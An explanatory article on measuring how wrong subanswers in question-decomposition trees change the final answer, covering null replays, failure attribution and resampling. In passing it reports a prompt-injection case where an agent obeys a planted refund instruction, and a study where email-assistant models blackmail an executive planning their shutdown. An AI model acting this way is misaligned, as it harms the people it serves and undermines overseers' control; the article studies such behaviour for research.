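# Replacing subanswers to measure their influence on the root answer of a decomposition tree

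## Decomposition trees and the errors in them

Question decomposition means answering a hard question by splitting it into easier subquestions, answering those, and combining the results. Subquestions may need splitting too, which produces a tree with the original question at its root. Researchers use the method with large language models partly because small questions are easier to answer and partly because a reader can check a series of small answers more easily than one large one. Some of these subanswers will be wrong, and a wrong one may or may not make the final answer wrong. Researchers can test this by replacing one subanswer with a wrong one, rerunning every step that depends on it, and checking whether the final answer changes.

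In a decomposition tree, a node is one subquestion and its answer. The answer at the top is the root answer, and the answer at any node below it is a subanswer. Recomposition is the step that forms a parent node's answer from the subanswers below it. The downstream solver is everything that runs after a subanswer and can use it: the model, its instructions, and any checks. A substitution replaces a recorded subanswer with another and re-runs the steps that depend on it.

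### How a tree produces its answer

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built such trees in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, using a procedure they call factored decomposition. A language model first receives the question and writes a list of subquestions, some of which contain a placeholder for the answer to another. The model then answers every subquestion that has no placeholder and rewrites the remaining list with those answers filled in. It repeats these two steps until it signals that it has enough information. For recomposition, the model receives the original question with all the subquestions and subanswers, and picks a final answer.

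One worked example in their prompt asks for the maiden name of the wife of the NBA's all-time leading scorer. The first subquestion asks who the player is, the second who his wife is, and the third what her maiden name is. If the first answer named the wrong player, the next two answers would be about the wrong woman.

The model answers each subquestion in a separate context that contains only the subquestion, standing instructions and examples. Radhakrishnan and colleagues left out the original question to keep hints in it from biasing the subanswers. This separation also makes errors easier to study, because a node can affect the rest of the tree only through the text of its subanswer, so replacing that text controls everything the node passes on. At recomposition, however, the context includes the original question, and the model may be able to answer it without the subanswers.

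*D²F-ReAG* (2026) describes a later variant that splits a question again whenever it remains unsolved, judges the reliability of each piece of reasoning, and uses a result to rewrite related subquestions only if that result passes. This check is part of the downstream solver and can stop an error that would otherwise pass through the tree.

### Three kinds of error on one small tree

In a small tree from Radhakrishnan and colleagues, the root question is whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore, and the choices are Yes and No. The two subquestions are when The Shins formed (1996) and when Paramore formed (2004). Recomposition compares the dates and returns Yes. Now suppose the date for The Shins is wrong.

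| Subanswer for The Shins | Recomposition | Root answer | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 (original) | compares 1996 with 2004 | Yes | none |
| 1998 | compares 1998 with 2004 | Yes | inconsequential |
| 2007 | accepts 2007 and compares it with 2004 | No | fatal |
| 2007 | rejects 2007 and restores the right date | Yes | recoverable |

An inconsequential error leaves the root answer right without any correction, because the root answer does not depend on the part that is wrong. A fatal error makes an otherwise correct root answer wrong. A recoverable error would do the same if a later step did not correct it.

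The size of an error is a poor guide to whether it changes the root answer. With Paramore's date at 2004, every year up to 2003 supports Yes and every year from 2004 on supports No. A date of 1896 is off by a century but, taken at face value, leaves the root answer unchanged, while 2004 is off by only eight years and reverses it.

In two trees that Radhakrishnan and colleagues deliberately corrupted, an altered subanswer changed the root answer in one but not the other. The question in the first was whether spiders can help eggplant farmers control parasites. Altering a subanswer to deny that spiders eat such pests changed the root answer from Yes to No. The question in the second was how to describe the fact that a shoe changes form at a certain heat, and the correct choice was its melting range. The altered subanswer denied this, but the model then generated another subquestion and answered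 it "The melting range, or none of these". That answer undid the error, though no text in the tree acknowledged one, and the root answer did not change.

### What the label belongs to

The date 2007 appears twice in the table, at the same node, under two different labels, because the label depends on what recomposition does with the date. That in turn depends heavily on the instructions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues told the recomposing model that the subanswers had been chosen for their accuracy and that it should "defer to them on all matters". A model that follows this instruction will accept 2007 even if it could have produced the correct date itself. If the same model were instead told to check the dates in the same tree first, the fatal error may become a recoverable one.

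Experiments on ordinary step-by-step reasoning support this. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) altered numbers in correct solutions to arithmetic word problems and had GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B continue from the altered text. All three models recovered more often when the number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. Telling the models to watch for mistakes raised total recovery slightly in GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, with no detectable change in Llama 3. The recovery rates are now dated, but whether a model recovered from an error at a given spot could depend on both the number inserted and the model, and nothing about newer models removes that dependence.

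Calling the Shins node "critical" is therefore incomplete, because whether a node is fatal, recoverable or inconsequential depends on the inserted answer, the downstream solver and the other subanswers. For example, inserting 2007 would be harmless if the tree dated Paramore to 2010. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) makes a similar point about interventions on any stage of a pipeline. A drop in errors after a change shows sensitivity to that specific change, but doesn't establish that the stage is the unique root cause. Averaging over many inserted answers can still give a node's typical influence, though that average depends on the chosen answers and solver as much as on the node.

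### Why a log cannot settle the label

Reading the logs of finished runs and labeling the errors in them would take less work than replacing subanswers, but a log may not show whether an error caused the root answer. Suppose a log gives 2007 as the date for The Shins and No as the root answer. The model may have reached No for a reason unrelated to the date, such as misreading which band the question put first, and might have answered No with 1996 as well. If the log gives 1998 instead, a reader can tell that the date doesn't explain the No, because 1998 still supports Yes. This is harder to check in a larger tree, where the link between a subanswer and the root is not a simple comparison of two numbers.

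A log with 2007 and Yes is also ambiguous. The model may have overruled the date during recomposition, or it may have ignored both dates and answered from memory. Since the recomposing model in this design outputs only the letter of its choice, its output can't show which happened. Longer outputs don't always help either, because Yee and colleagues found many cases in which a model returned to the right answer without writing anything about having met an error.

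Errors that models make unprompted sometimes leave the final answer correct, for several reasons. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from three current models and used physicists and a debate between language models to look for the first false step. They found an error in 107 solutions, 24 of which still reached the right answer. In eight of the 24, the model had repaired the error or made it in an exploratory branch. Seven errors were in side remarks, and seven were arithmetic or algebra slips that did not affect the requested answer.

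The remaining two solutions lacked a valid argument and reached the right answer by luck. One had to count how many of a certain set of eigenvalues (characteristic values of an equation) lie below 14. The model wrongly treated two of these eigenvalues as equal, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so the count was still right, for the same reason that 1998 does no harm in the band tree.

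These categories come from reading the solutions, and Yeadon and colleagues warn that the repaired cases depend especially on how one distinguishes exploration from error. For the main labels, they recorded the first false step rather than the step most responsible for the answer, because they judged responsibility harder to assess reliably. Even so, when both groups of annotators named a step, they named the same one only 51.4% of the time. For the 83 solutions with an error and a wrong answer, reading the text can establish only that the two occur together, not that the error caused the wrong answer.

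Most work on this problem concerns agents, language models that carry out a task in many steps and call tools on the way. Finding the error that mattered poses the same difficulty in an agent's run, although the run is not a decomposition tree. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) gathered failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems and noted that a run may contain several mistakes, only some of which lead to failure. They called a mistake decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and letting the later steps adjust, would turn the failed run into a successful one. Three experts applied this definition by reading the logs, which took them about 84 hours, and each was unsure of between 15% and 30% of the labels.

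Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-examined 29 of these cases in *DoVer* and judged the label uncertain in 14. In seven, they could find no clear error at the step the experts had marked. The quality of the labels matters a good deal for any model that has to reproduce them. GPT-5 named the marked step in 53% of the cases that Ma and colleagues considered certain and in 7% of the others.

Automatic labelling has improved since Zhang and colleagues reported a best step-level accuracy of 14.2%. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trace how an error spreads from step to step, to exclude deviations that a later step corrected and symptoms of an earlier mistake. They beat the previous best on the two parts of the same benchmark by 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points. However, their last stage is a model's judgement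 of what would have happened after a repair, and the benchmark's answers are experts' judgements of the same kind. Higher agreement between the two is useful for debugging, but it cannot show that either is right about the cause.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) makes the general objection that a label assigned by reading a completed transcript cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. It cites a well-known catalogue of agent failures whose compilers found that verification failures also appear frequently in successful runs.

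### Intervening instead of observing

The remedy is to change the suspected step and rerun the steps after it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that reads a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund, looks up the order, decides to refund, and issues the refund. The last step is the harmful action, but the agent has already made the decision by then. Rerunning the agent from each step in turn shows how late a different outcome was still possible. A single rerun proves little because a language model can answer differently each time, so Shah compares distributions of outcomes over many runs.

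There is a further reason to intervene on subanswers. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, argues that no observation reliably reveals whether a model has a given subtask right internally, so the experimenter has to put the right or wrong answer into the prompt. It treats leaving the model unassisted as a separate condition. Similarly, in the band tree, a model that produces its own date for The Shins is in a different situation from one that is given 2007, even if its own date is also wrong.

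Interventions on agents mostly repair a mistake in a failed run, which tests whether the run would have succeeded without it. A substitution test usually plants a mistake in a successful run, which tests whether that mistake is enough to cause a failure. The two methods can give different results. For instance, if a run contains two errors and either alone would have made it fail, repairing one won't prevent the failure, even though that error is enough to cause it.

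Neither kind of test always gives a definite result. Ma and colleagues could confirm or refute 30% to 60% of their hypotheses about failed runs, depending on task difficulty, and they found failures that any of several repairs could fix. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports checking at every point of 596 failed runs whether the remaining correct actions could still reach the goal. The answer changed from yes to no at some step in only 66 runs. This happened in 36.4% of the failed runs on airline tasks and 2.3% of those on retail tasks, so whether a run has a single decisive step seems to depend largely on the kind of task. *TrajAudit* (2026) describes a test that corrected the marked step in 30 coding runs and let the agent continue, but it claims only that the step lay on a causal path to the failure.

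If the root answer is still right after a substitution, the error may have been recoverable or it may not have mattered. Before running their experiments, Yee and colleagues checked by hand that each number they altered was essential to the result, so that a right answer could only mean recovery. On the band tree, this means inserting 2007 and leaving 1998 alone.

### A changed answer and a wrong answer

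After replacing a subanswer, an experimenter can check whether the root answer changed or whether it became wrong. Radhakrishnan and colleagues counted changes because they were studying faithfulness, the degree to which a model's stated reasoning reflects the process that produced its answer. For that purpose, any change is evidence that the model used its subanswers. The count is too broad for identifying which errors do damage, because it can include changes that correct a wrong root answer. Factored decomposition answered 81.8% of their questions correctly, so about 18% of root answers were wrong before any subanswer was corrupted, and on a yes-or-no question, changing a wrong answer makes it right.

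The change rate is the share of substitutions after which the root answer differs from the original, whether or not the original was correct. The fatal-error fraction uses only trees whose original root answer is correct. It is the share of inserted errors after which the root answer is wrong, minus the share of null replays in which it is wrong. A null replay is a control run that keeps the original subanswer and resamples the same later steps.

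The change rate can differ from the fatal-error fraction, as in this invented example. Of 100 trees, 82 have a right root answer and 18 a wrong one. Inserting one error in each tree changes 30 root answers, a change rate of 30%. Of those 30 answers, 6 were already wrong and 24 were right, so 29% of the 82 right answers have turned wrong. If 4 of the 82 (5%) also turn wrong in the null replay, subtracting them leaves a fatal-error fraction of 24%.

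## How a substitution test is run

A substitution test has six steps:

1. Record a full run of the tree, including the text and settings of every model call, its output, and the subanswers it received.
2. Select a node below the root.
3. Replace its subanswer with a wrong one.
4. Rerun every step that received this subanswer, then every step that received a new output from those, up to the root. Keep the recorded text everywhere else.
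5. Mark the new root answer as right or wrong.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 several times with the substitute, and the same number of times with the original subanswer.

The experimenter then moves on to another substitute, node or tree.

Replacing a node's answer requires rerunning its ancestors (the nodes on the path from it to the root) and any other node whose subquestion contained that answer. In the band tree, replacing the date for The Shins means rerunning only the final recomposition. In the question about the basketball player's wife, replacing the first answer means answering the other two subquestions again.

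The step that writes the subquestions may need rerunning too. In the shoe question, the model corrected an error by writing another subquestion. If Radhakrishnan and colleagues had kept the recorded list of subquestions, the model might have seemed unable to correct it.

Agents need more elaborate recording than question trees because they also call tools. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, built a system called SymTrace that intercepts every request to a model or tool, stores it with its response, and maps which events depended on which. To replay a run, SymTrace restarts the agents and feeds them the stored responses up to a chosen point, stopping if any request differs from the record. After that point, all calls are live. In a tree whose nodes exchange only text, saving the prompts and outputs is enough. But rerunning nodes that search the web can introduce changes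 unrelated to the substitution. In one replay by Luan and colleagues, Wikipedia refused a request that it had answered in the original run.

### The effect of a substitute

The effect of a substitute is the difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(root wrong | substitute) − P(root wrong | null replay)

Suppose an experimenter inserts 2007 as the date for The Shins, runs the recomposition ten times, and gets the wrong answer nine times. The null replay, which keeps the original 1996, gives the wrong answer once in ten runs. The effect of 2007 is therefore 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If 1998 also gives one wrong answer in ten, its effect is zero, and the single wrong answer is no evidence that inserting 1998 changed the result.

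Averaged over many inserted errors, this effect gives the fatal-error fraction.

### Why the null replay is necessary

A root answer may change between runs even if nothing below it in the tree has changed. Setting the temperature (which controls how randomly the model chooses each word) to zero doesn't fully prevent this. Shah notes that hosted models still vary because small rounding differences depend on how the server batches requests, and that some current models may not accept a temperature setting.

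Luan and colleagues saw large variation even with the temperature set to zero throughout. They reran 54 successful agent runs from the start, three times each. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. Some of this variation may have come from the web tools rather than the model. Either way, if someone had planted an error in each rerun and compared the result with the original success, many of these failures would have looked like effects of the error.

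A failed run may also succeed when it is simply run again, which can make a repair look effective. Luan and colleagues gave 536 failed runs up to three fresh attempts with no guidance, and 6.90% of them succeeded. The success rate was 4.29% when the system was asked to reflect on its failed answer, and 3.73% when a separate critic was added. Without the unguided reruns for comparison, it would have been easy to credit the feedback for the successes that followed it.

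*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites the 6.90% figure and builds a null replay into every score. The benchmark tests whether a model can find and fix the mistake in another agent's failed run of back-office work for a simulated online retailer. The model reads the log, picks one step, and proposes one replacement action. The software then re-executes every recorded action before that step and checks that each tool output matches the original byte for byte. It carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue on its own, five times. It also does this five times with the agent's original action in place of the replacement, a control the paper calls a paired placebo. The score, called causal repair, is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the placebo.

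The placebo matters because agents often recover unaided. When Canale and Soulis picked steps at random and replayed the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. The best model in their test, Grok 4.7, had a raw success rate of 55.8% and a causal repair of 51.3 points, so at the steps Grok chose, the placebo succeeded only about 4.5% of the time. The chance of spontaneous recovery therefore depends heavily on where the replay starts. In a tree, the placebo needs to start from the same node as the substitution, because a single baseline for the whole tree could be far too high for some nodes and too low for others.

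### Choosing runs that are stable enough to test

Canale and Soulis also used null replays to decide which runs to include. They started with 78 failed runs and 65 successful ones. They replayed each run five times from just before its first irreversible action, such as a refund, with the agent's original action in place. They kept a failed run only if at most 20% of its replays succeeded, and a successful run only if at least 80% did. This left 62 failures and 41 successes.

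More than a third of the successful runs dropped out. This matters for substitution tests because they normally start from a right answer. A root answer that was right once may be right only half the time, and a tester would then learn little about a subanswer's influence by planting an error in it.

Repeated failure doesn't guarantee stability either. Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, and found only three tasks that it failed in at least two of three attempts. When they replayed its original actions, it succeeded 60% to 80% of the time, so they couldn't use any of them.

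After this kind of screening, the fatal-error fraction describes only stable trees, and unstable ones may respond differently to errors. The screening runs also make a poor baseline. A tree whose null replay is wrong 30% of the time still has about an even chance of passing the screen by giving at most one wrong answer in five runs, and those runs would then understate how often it goes wrong by itself. Fresh null replays avoid this problem, and Canale and Soulis ran new ones at each step they scored.

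### Checking that the replay starts in the right place

A null replay should start from the same state as the original run, but errors in restoring that state can be hard to see. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* reports a test of this in a simulated environment where tools sometimes fail at random. The test used a fixed list of actions instead of a language model and restored five copies of each of 24 saved states. The five copies of a state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

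The saved states had left out the position of the random-number generator, so the restored copies all drew the same wrong sequence of tool failures. Saving that position removed every difference. The final score was identical in all cases, so checking only final scores would not have revealed the fault.

Null replays can therefore agree with each other without matching the original run. A mismatch matters for claims about what would have happened in the original run. It matters less for comparing a substitute with its null replay, since both can start from the same restored state, which keeps the comparison fair. In a tree without tools, the state consists of the recorded text and the model settings, and comparing the rebuilt prompts with the recorded ones checks most of it.

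### A rule for labelling errors

The effect is a number between −1 and 1, but a label is often more convenient. The rule below applies to trees whose original root answer was right and whose null replay is wrong in at most 20% of runs.

| Root wrong with the substitute | Would the substitute make the root wrong if accepted? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| at least 80% of runs | yes | fatal |
| at most 20% of runs | yes | recoverable |
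| at most 20% of runs | no | inconsequential |
| anything else | either | none; report the effect |

The thresholds are a convention taken from Canale and Soulis, who used them for screening runs. An experimenter could equally choose 10% and 90%, which would leave more errors unlabeled. Because the labels depend on this choice, it's better to publish the effects alongside them.

With five runs, an error counts as fatal under the rule if four or five root answers are wrong. An error that makes the root answer wrong 60% of the time would count as fatal in about a third of experiments, so labels based on five runs are rough.

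The experimenter should answer the question in the middle column before running the test, as Yee and colleagues did. Even then, the "recoverable" label applies to both a model that corrects the wrong date and one that never uses it.

It also helps to decide in advance how to count runs that produce no usable answer. In ReplayRCA, Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of its output budget on 7 of 62 cases. Canale and Soulis scored these as zero, which put the model fourth. It would have come first if they had counted only its valid answers.

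### When the original root answer was wrong

Trees whose root answer was already wrong don't count toward the fatal-error fraction, but they can be used for the opposite test, in which the experimenter replaces a wrong subanswer with a correct one and checks whether the root answer becomes right. This test follows the definition of a decisive error that Zhang and colleagues use for agents. The effect of the replacement is P(root right | correct subanswer) − P(root right | null replay), which has the same form as causal repair. The null replay is just as necessary here, because some wrong root answers become right on a rerun even when no subanswer is replaced.

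A right answer after a repair may still rest on a bad argument. In one task from the study by Luan and colleagues, agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, but they never found the weather records. In an unguided rerun, they still gave the accepted answer of 30%, but acknowledged basing it on general historical patterns. The automatic check marked the run as a success, although the rerun had not fixed the original failure.

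Results from the two tests should stay separate because they can disagree when a run contains more than one error. Shah uses Shapley values to divide responsibility among steps that act together.

### The run-forward problem

Rerunning a process from an early step also reruns every later step, including the one that decided the outcome. Shah points out that this can make an irrelevant step look influential.

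In an invented example, an agent greets a customer, looks up the order, decides to give a refund it shouldn't, and issues the refund. The agent makes this bad decision 40% of the time. If an experimenter has the agent write a new greeting and continue from there, the agent also has to decide about the refund again, and only 40% of the reruns end badly. Because the recorded run did end badly, redrawing the greeting appears to lower the chance of failure by 60 percentage points. Redrawing the decision gives the same drop, so the experimenter can't tell the two steps apart by its size.

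Shah's solution is a point-of-commitment rule, which picks the latest step at which redrawing still changes the outcome. Redrawing counts as changing the outcome if a confidence interval for the effect excludes zero. In the example, redrawing the decision can still save the run but redrawing the last step can't, so the rule picks the decision. Shah checked the rule on an artificial three-step process whose middle step was known to be decisive, and the rule identified that step. He didn't check it on real agent runs with known causes, which would be a harder test.

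The point-of-commitment rule can select a different step from the rule used by Zhang and colleagues, who choose the earliest step at which a correction would have saved the run. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that fails to read a policy at step 5 and then issues the wrong refund at step 40. Correcting either step could lead to success, so the earliest-step rule selects step 5, while the point-of-commitment rule selects step 40 as long as the agent sometimes gets the amount right when it tries again. Which rule is more useful depends on whether one wants to know where the trouble began or where it was last avoidable.

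A substitution test with a null replay already avoids the false effect in the greeting example. The experimenter would insert a different greeting in one set of reruns and keep the original in the other. The agent decides about the refund again in both sets, so both end badly 40% of the time and the effect is zero. Shah's method instead compares reruns with the recorded outcome. His "null intervention" also redraws the chosen step, whereas a null replay keeps it.

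One failed run in ReplayRCA seems to show the problem in practice. The agent issued a refund at step 42 and sent the customer a faulty email at step 43. One of five continuations succeeded when Canale and Soulis replayed the original email, compared with three of five when they replayed the original refund and the agent had to write the email again. They corrected nothing in either case. Five runs per case are too few to rule out chance, but the difference is in the expected direction.

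Even when the null replay removes the false effect, the extra redrawing adds noise. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to replay in general in *Who Broke the System?*, arguing that changing one step in a multi-agent system often changes later prompts, tool results and coordination, so the verdict may differ between replays.

The problem is smaller in a tree because most of the tree doesn't need rerunning. In a chain of 15 steps, replacing the first output means redrawing the other 14. A tree with eight leaves in which every parent combines two answers also has 15 nodes, but each leaf has only three ancestors. Replacing a leaf's answer means redrawing only those three, and the other 11 nodes stay the same. A decisive mistake in another branch therefore can't disappear by chance.

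This protection is incomplete. Every test redraws the root's recomposition, so an unreliable recomposition adds noise to every node's result. If subquestions use each other's answers, as in the question about the player's wife, the tree behaves like a chain at that point. The point-of-commitment rule can still help in a tree, but only along the path from a node to the root, because separate branches have no meaningful order.

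### Direct and total effects

After replacing a subanswer, the experimenter has to decide which later steps to rerun. Rerunning all of them measures the total effect on the root answer. Rerunning only the final recomposition, with the other subanswers kept at their recorded text, measures a direct effect.

The total and direct effects can differ greatly. In the question about the basketball player, suppose the experimenter replaces the first answer with the wrong player. To measure the total effect, the experimenter has the model look up this player's wife and then her maiden name, so the root answer will probably be wrong. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter gives the recomposing model the wrong player's name and the correct maiden name. The model can copy the maiden name, so the direct effect may be close to zero.

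The total effect is usually the better measure of how much damage an error does, since a real error at that node would also pass through the later subquestions. The direct effect helps explain the damage. If the total effect is large and the direct effect is small, the error does most of its harm through other subanswers, and checking those might stop it.

Direct effects can involve combinations that would never occur naturally, such as a wife's maiden name paired with a player she never married. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* describes a similar problem with agents. If an agent has deleted a file by mistake and the experimenter removes the deletion from its history without restoring the file, the agent faces a situation that no real run would produce. Editing only the history measures a direct effect of what the agent reads. To measure the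 total effect, the experimenter has to go back to before the deletion, or change the history and the environment together.

In a chain of model calls, a direct effect is hard to measure because later steps keep producing new text. Shah says measuring it would require the same random draws in both sets of reruns, which is difficult once the prompts have diverged, and he leaves it for later work. A direct effect is easier to measure in a tree because the experimenter can hold any subanswer fixed by pasting in its recorded text.

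### Asking a model to read the log instead

Asking a language model to find the mistake in the log of a failed run is simpler than replaying the run. Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of doing this on Who&When, their collection of failed agent runs. They gave the model the whole log at once, showed it one step at a time until it reported a mistake, or had it repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the mistake. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only about 14%. On the longer logs from a hand-built system, every method identified the right step in less than 9% of cases.

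Later methods do much better. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* lists best published step-level accuracies of 52% for the automatically generated systems in Who&When and 28% for the hand-built one. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on the internal activations of a language model as it processed the log, instead of asking the model for a verdict. They improved on the strongest method they compared against by 5.65 percentage points on the automatically generated systems and 9.19 on the hand-built one. All these scores still measure agreement with the experts' labels.

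A method may score well without reading the log. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* reports that always naming the last step is correct 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of customer-service runs collected for that study. Canale and Soulis describe this result more broadly, as applying to existing benchmarks. In most of the failures in those runs, the agent gave up early. No step in such a failure made success impossible, so by convention the label goes to the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at or near the end. On the hand-built part of Who&When, the last-step rule is right only 12% of the time, though this still beats the best result that Zhang and colleagues reported there. On failures where a replay could confirm the decisive step, the rule does little better than guessing.

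The convention also affects models' scores. On one of these sets, a Mistral model named the labelled step in 41% of runs, and in 85% after it was told that giving up counts as the decisive step. Most of its errors had come from using a different definition rather than from misreading the runs.

Planting errors on purpose gives more certain labels but can leave other clues to their location. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examines Who&When Pro, a later benchmark whose makers inserted an error at one step of each run. In runs by a text-game agent, GPT-4.1 found the faulty step 58.8% of the time. Choosing the last step with written reasoning found it 99.7% of the time, because the insertion process left no reasoning after the error. A model could therefore score well on such logs by spotting the insertion, without understanding why the run failed.

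It is harder to score well on replay with such shortcuts. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to intervene at the last step of every run, its causal repair fell from 45.2 points to 28.1. They also compared the models' scores with how often each model chose the step that most others chose. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the consensus most often, on 87% of the runs, but came eighth in causal repair. The causal repair ranking is uncertain, because no difference between any two of the 13 models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even so, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.43, which suggests that agreeing with other models on where a run went wrong and fixing it are different skills.

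Reading logs can still help decide which steps to test. Luan and colleagues used fixed rules and a model judge to flag suspicious steps, then replayed each run from the flagged step with an instruction based on the suspected problem. This repaired 20.15% of the 536 failures, compared with 3.73% when they intervened at a random step without such an instruction. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing a better step and how much from giving better guidance. For a large tree, a model could read the record and suggest the nodes most likely to matter. Substitution tests could then check those nodes, plus a few random ones to find any the model missed.

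## Choosing the wrong answer to insert

The result of a substitution test depends on what the experimenter inserts. The table lists the main options for replacing the year The Shins formed in the band tree, where the right answer is 1996 and the other band formed in 2004.

| Substitute | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | a blank | whether the root answer needs this subanswer |
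| Random text | "copper lantern seven" | whether later steps can cope with an unusable subanswer |
| Paraphrase | "The band got together in 1996" | sensitivity to wording alone |
| Plausible wrong answer written by a model | 2001 | whether the root answer survives a mistake that doesn't stand out |
| Wrong answer that implies a different root answer | 2007 | whether the root answer follows the subanswer |
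| Fresh wrong answer from the model that runs the tree | any wrong date it produces | how much harm the model's own errors do |

If the root answer stays right after a subanswer is deleted, the recomposing model may have been able to produce the date without it. The model might still use 2007 if the tree supplied it, so a correct root answer after a deletion doesn't mean that the root answer would stay right if the subanswer were wrong.

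Removed content can also come back in a later step. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied this in four reasoning models that played a company's email assistant. The assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and it sometimes blackmails him. Macar and colleagues took reasoning that had led to blackmail, replaced one sentence with one of different meaning, and let the model continue. After a single replacement, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. When they counted only the runs in which the removed idea never reappeared, sentences that laid out a plan stood out as more important. After deleting a subanswer from a tree, an experimenter should therefore check whether a later node has restated it.

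Random text resembles a fault such as garbled tool output. A model can easily detect that it is useless, so inserting it gives little evidence of how much a plausible wrong answer would affect the root answer.

A paraphrase of the original subanswer is a control, like the null replay, and should not change the root answer. Suppose the root answer is wrong in 10% of null replays but in 30% of runs with a paraphrased subanswer. Some of the apparent effect of any substitute would then come from the new wording, and the paraphrase would be the better baseline. The paraphrase has to keep all the information in the original, so "the late nineties" could not replace an exact year.

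A language model can easily write plausible wrong answers for any node. Many will be harmless, as 2001 is here, so the result mixes errors that could have changed the root answer with errors that could not have. Someone also has to check that each answer is wrong.

To test whether the tree uses a subanswer, an experimenter should choose a substitute that implies a particular root answer. This works best with more than two choices. Suppose the question is which of four bands formed first, and a false date makes Paramore the earliest. A switch to Paramore suggests that the model followed the date, while a switch to one of the other two bands suggests confusion. The next section describes an experiment on short reasoning chains that scores substitutions by whether the answer changes to the one the substitute implies. Such substitutes overstate the harm of a typical error, however, because they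 are chosen to change the root answer.

### Resampling from the same model

For the last option in the table, the experimenter asks the model the same subquestion many times and uses the answers that differ from the original, instead of writing errors by hand.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used this idea to find the most influential sentences in a model's written reasoning. They took ten hard mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they recorded one correct and one incorrect solution, with an average length of 144 sentences. At each sentence they ran the model 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence and continued from there. They then compared the final answers:

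importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

Here Sᵢ is the original sentence, and A is the final answer when Sᵢ is kept. Tᵢ is the new sentence, and A′ is the final answer that follows it. The symbol ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions p and q over possible answers a, it is the sum over a of p(a) × log[p(a)/q(a)].

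For example, suppose the band tree returns Yes 90% of the time with the original date and 50% of the time with other dates. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. It would also be 0.51 if the original date gave Yes only 10% of the time and the new dates raised this to 50%. The divergence measures the size of a change but not whether it is damage or improvement. The difference in error rates used for the fatal-error fraction distinguishes the two, since it is +0.4 in the first case and −0.4 in the second.

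The condition Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ matters because a model often writes the same thing again, and those samples don't show what would happen without the sentence. Bogdan and colleagues converted each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and kept only new sentences whose similarity to the original was below 0.8, the median in their data. This filter suits long reasoning better than short factual subanswers. "The Shins formed in 1996" and "The Shins formed in 2007" differ only in the year and might count as similar, even though the root answer depends on the year. In a tree, it's safer to compare the answers themselves. The filter also keeps sentences that are different but correct, whereas a test of fatal errors needs only wrong ones.

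Some sentences are overdetermined, meaning the preceding text constrains them so strongly that nearly every resample says the same thing. Calculations and restatements of the problem were overdetermined more often than plans and expressions of doubt. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimate becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten resamples differ in meaning. If a model gives 1996 as the date for The Shins in 99 of 100 samples, only one sample gives a different date, and getting ten that do would take about 1,000 samples.

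An overdetermined subanswer can still be essential to the root answer. If the model almost never gets the date wrong, its errors at that node do little harm overall, but a wrong date from another source, such as a faulty database, could still make the root answer wrong. Resampling measures the risk from the model's own errors well. To measure the risk from other sources, the experimenter has to insert a wrong date deliberately.

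Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences that stated plans or expressed doubt influenced the final answer more than sentences that recalled facts or contained calculations. They found a similar pattern in a second, smaller model. An older method, which involves interrupting the model after each sentence and making it answer immediately, had ranked calculations highest.

One problem, which asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, helps explain the difference. The model began by giving each of the five digits four binary digits, for a total of 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three, so the answer is 19. In the 13th sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations that reached 19 rose sharply. Demanding an immediate answer did not reveal this effect, because the model had not yet done the conversion. In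 a tree, an experimenter who doesn't rerun later subquestions could likewise miss the influence of a subanswer that changes them.

Hiding sentences ranked them rather differently from replacing them. Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time, a kind of deletion inside the model, and measured the effect on later sentences. The results had an average rank correlation of 0.20 with those from resampling. The researchers consider this correlation substantial because the two methods capture partly different things and resampling is noisy, but it is too weak for one method to substitute for the other.

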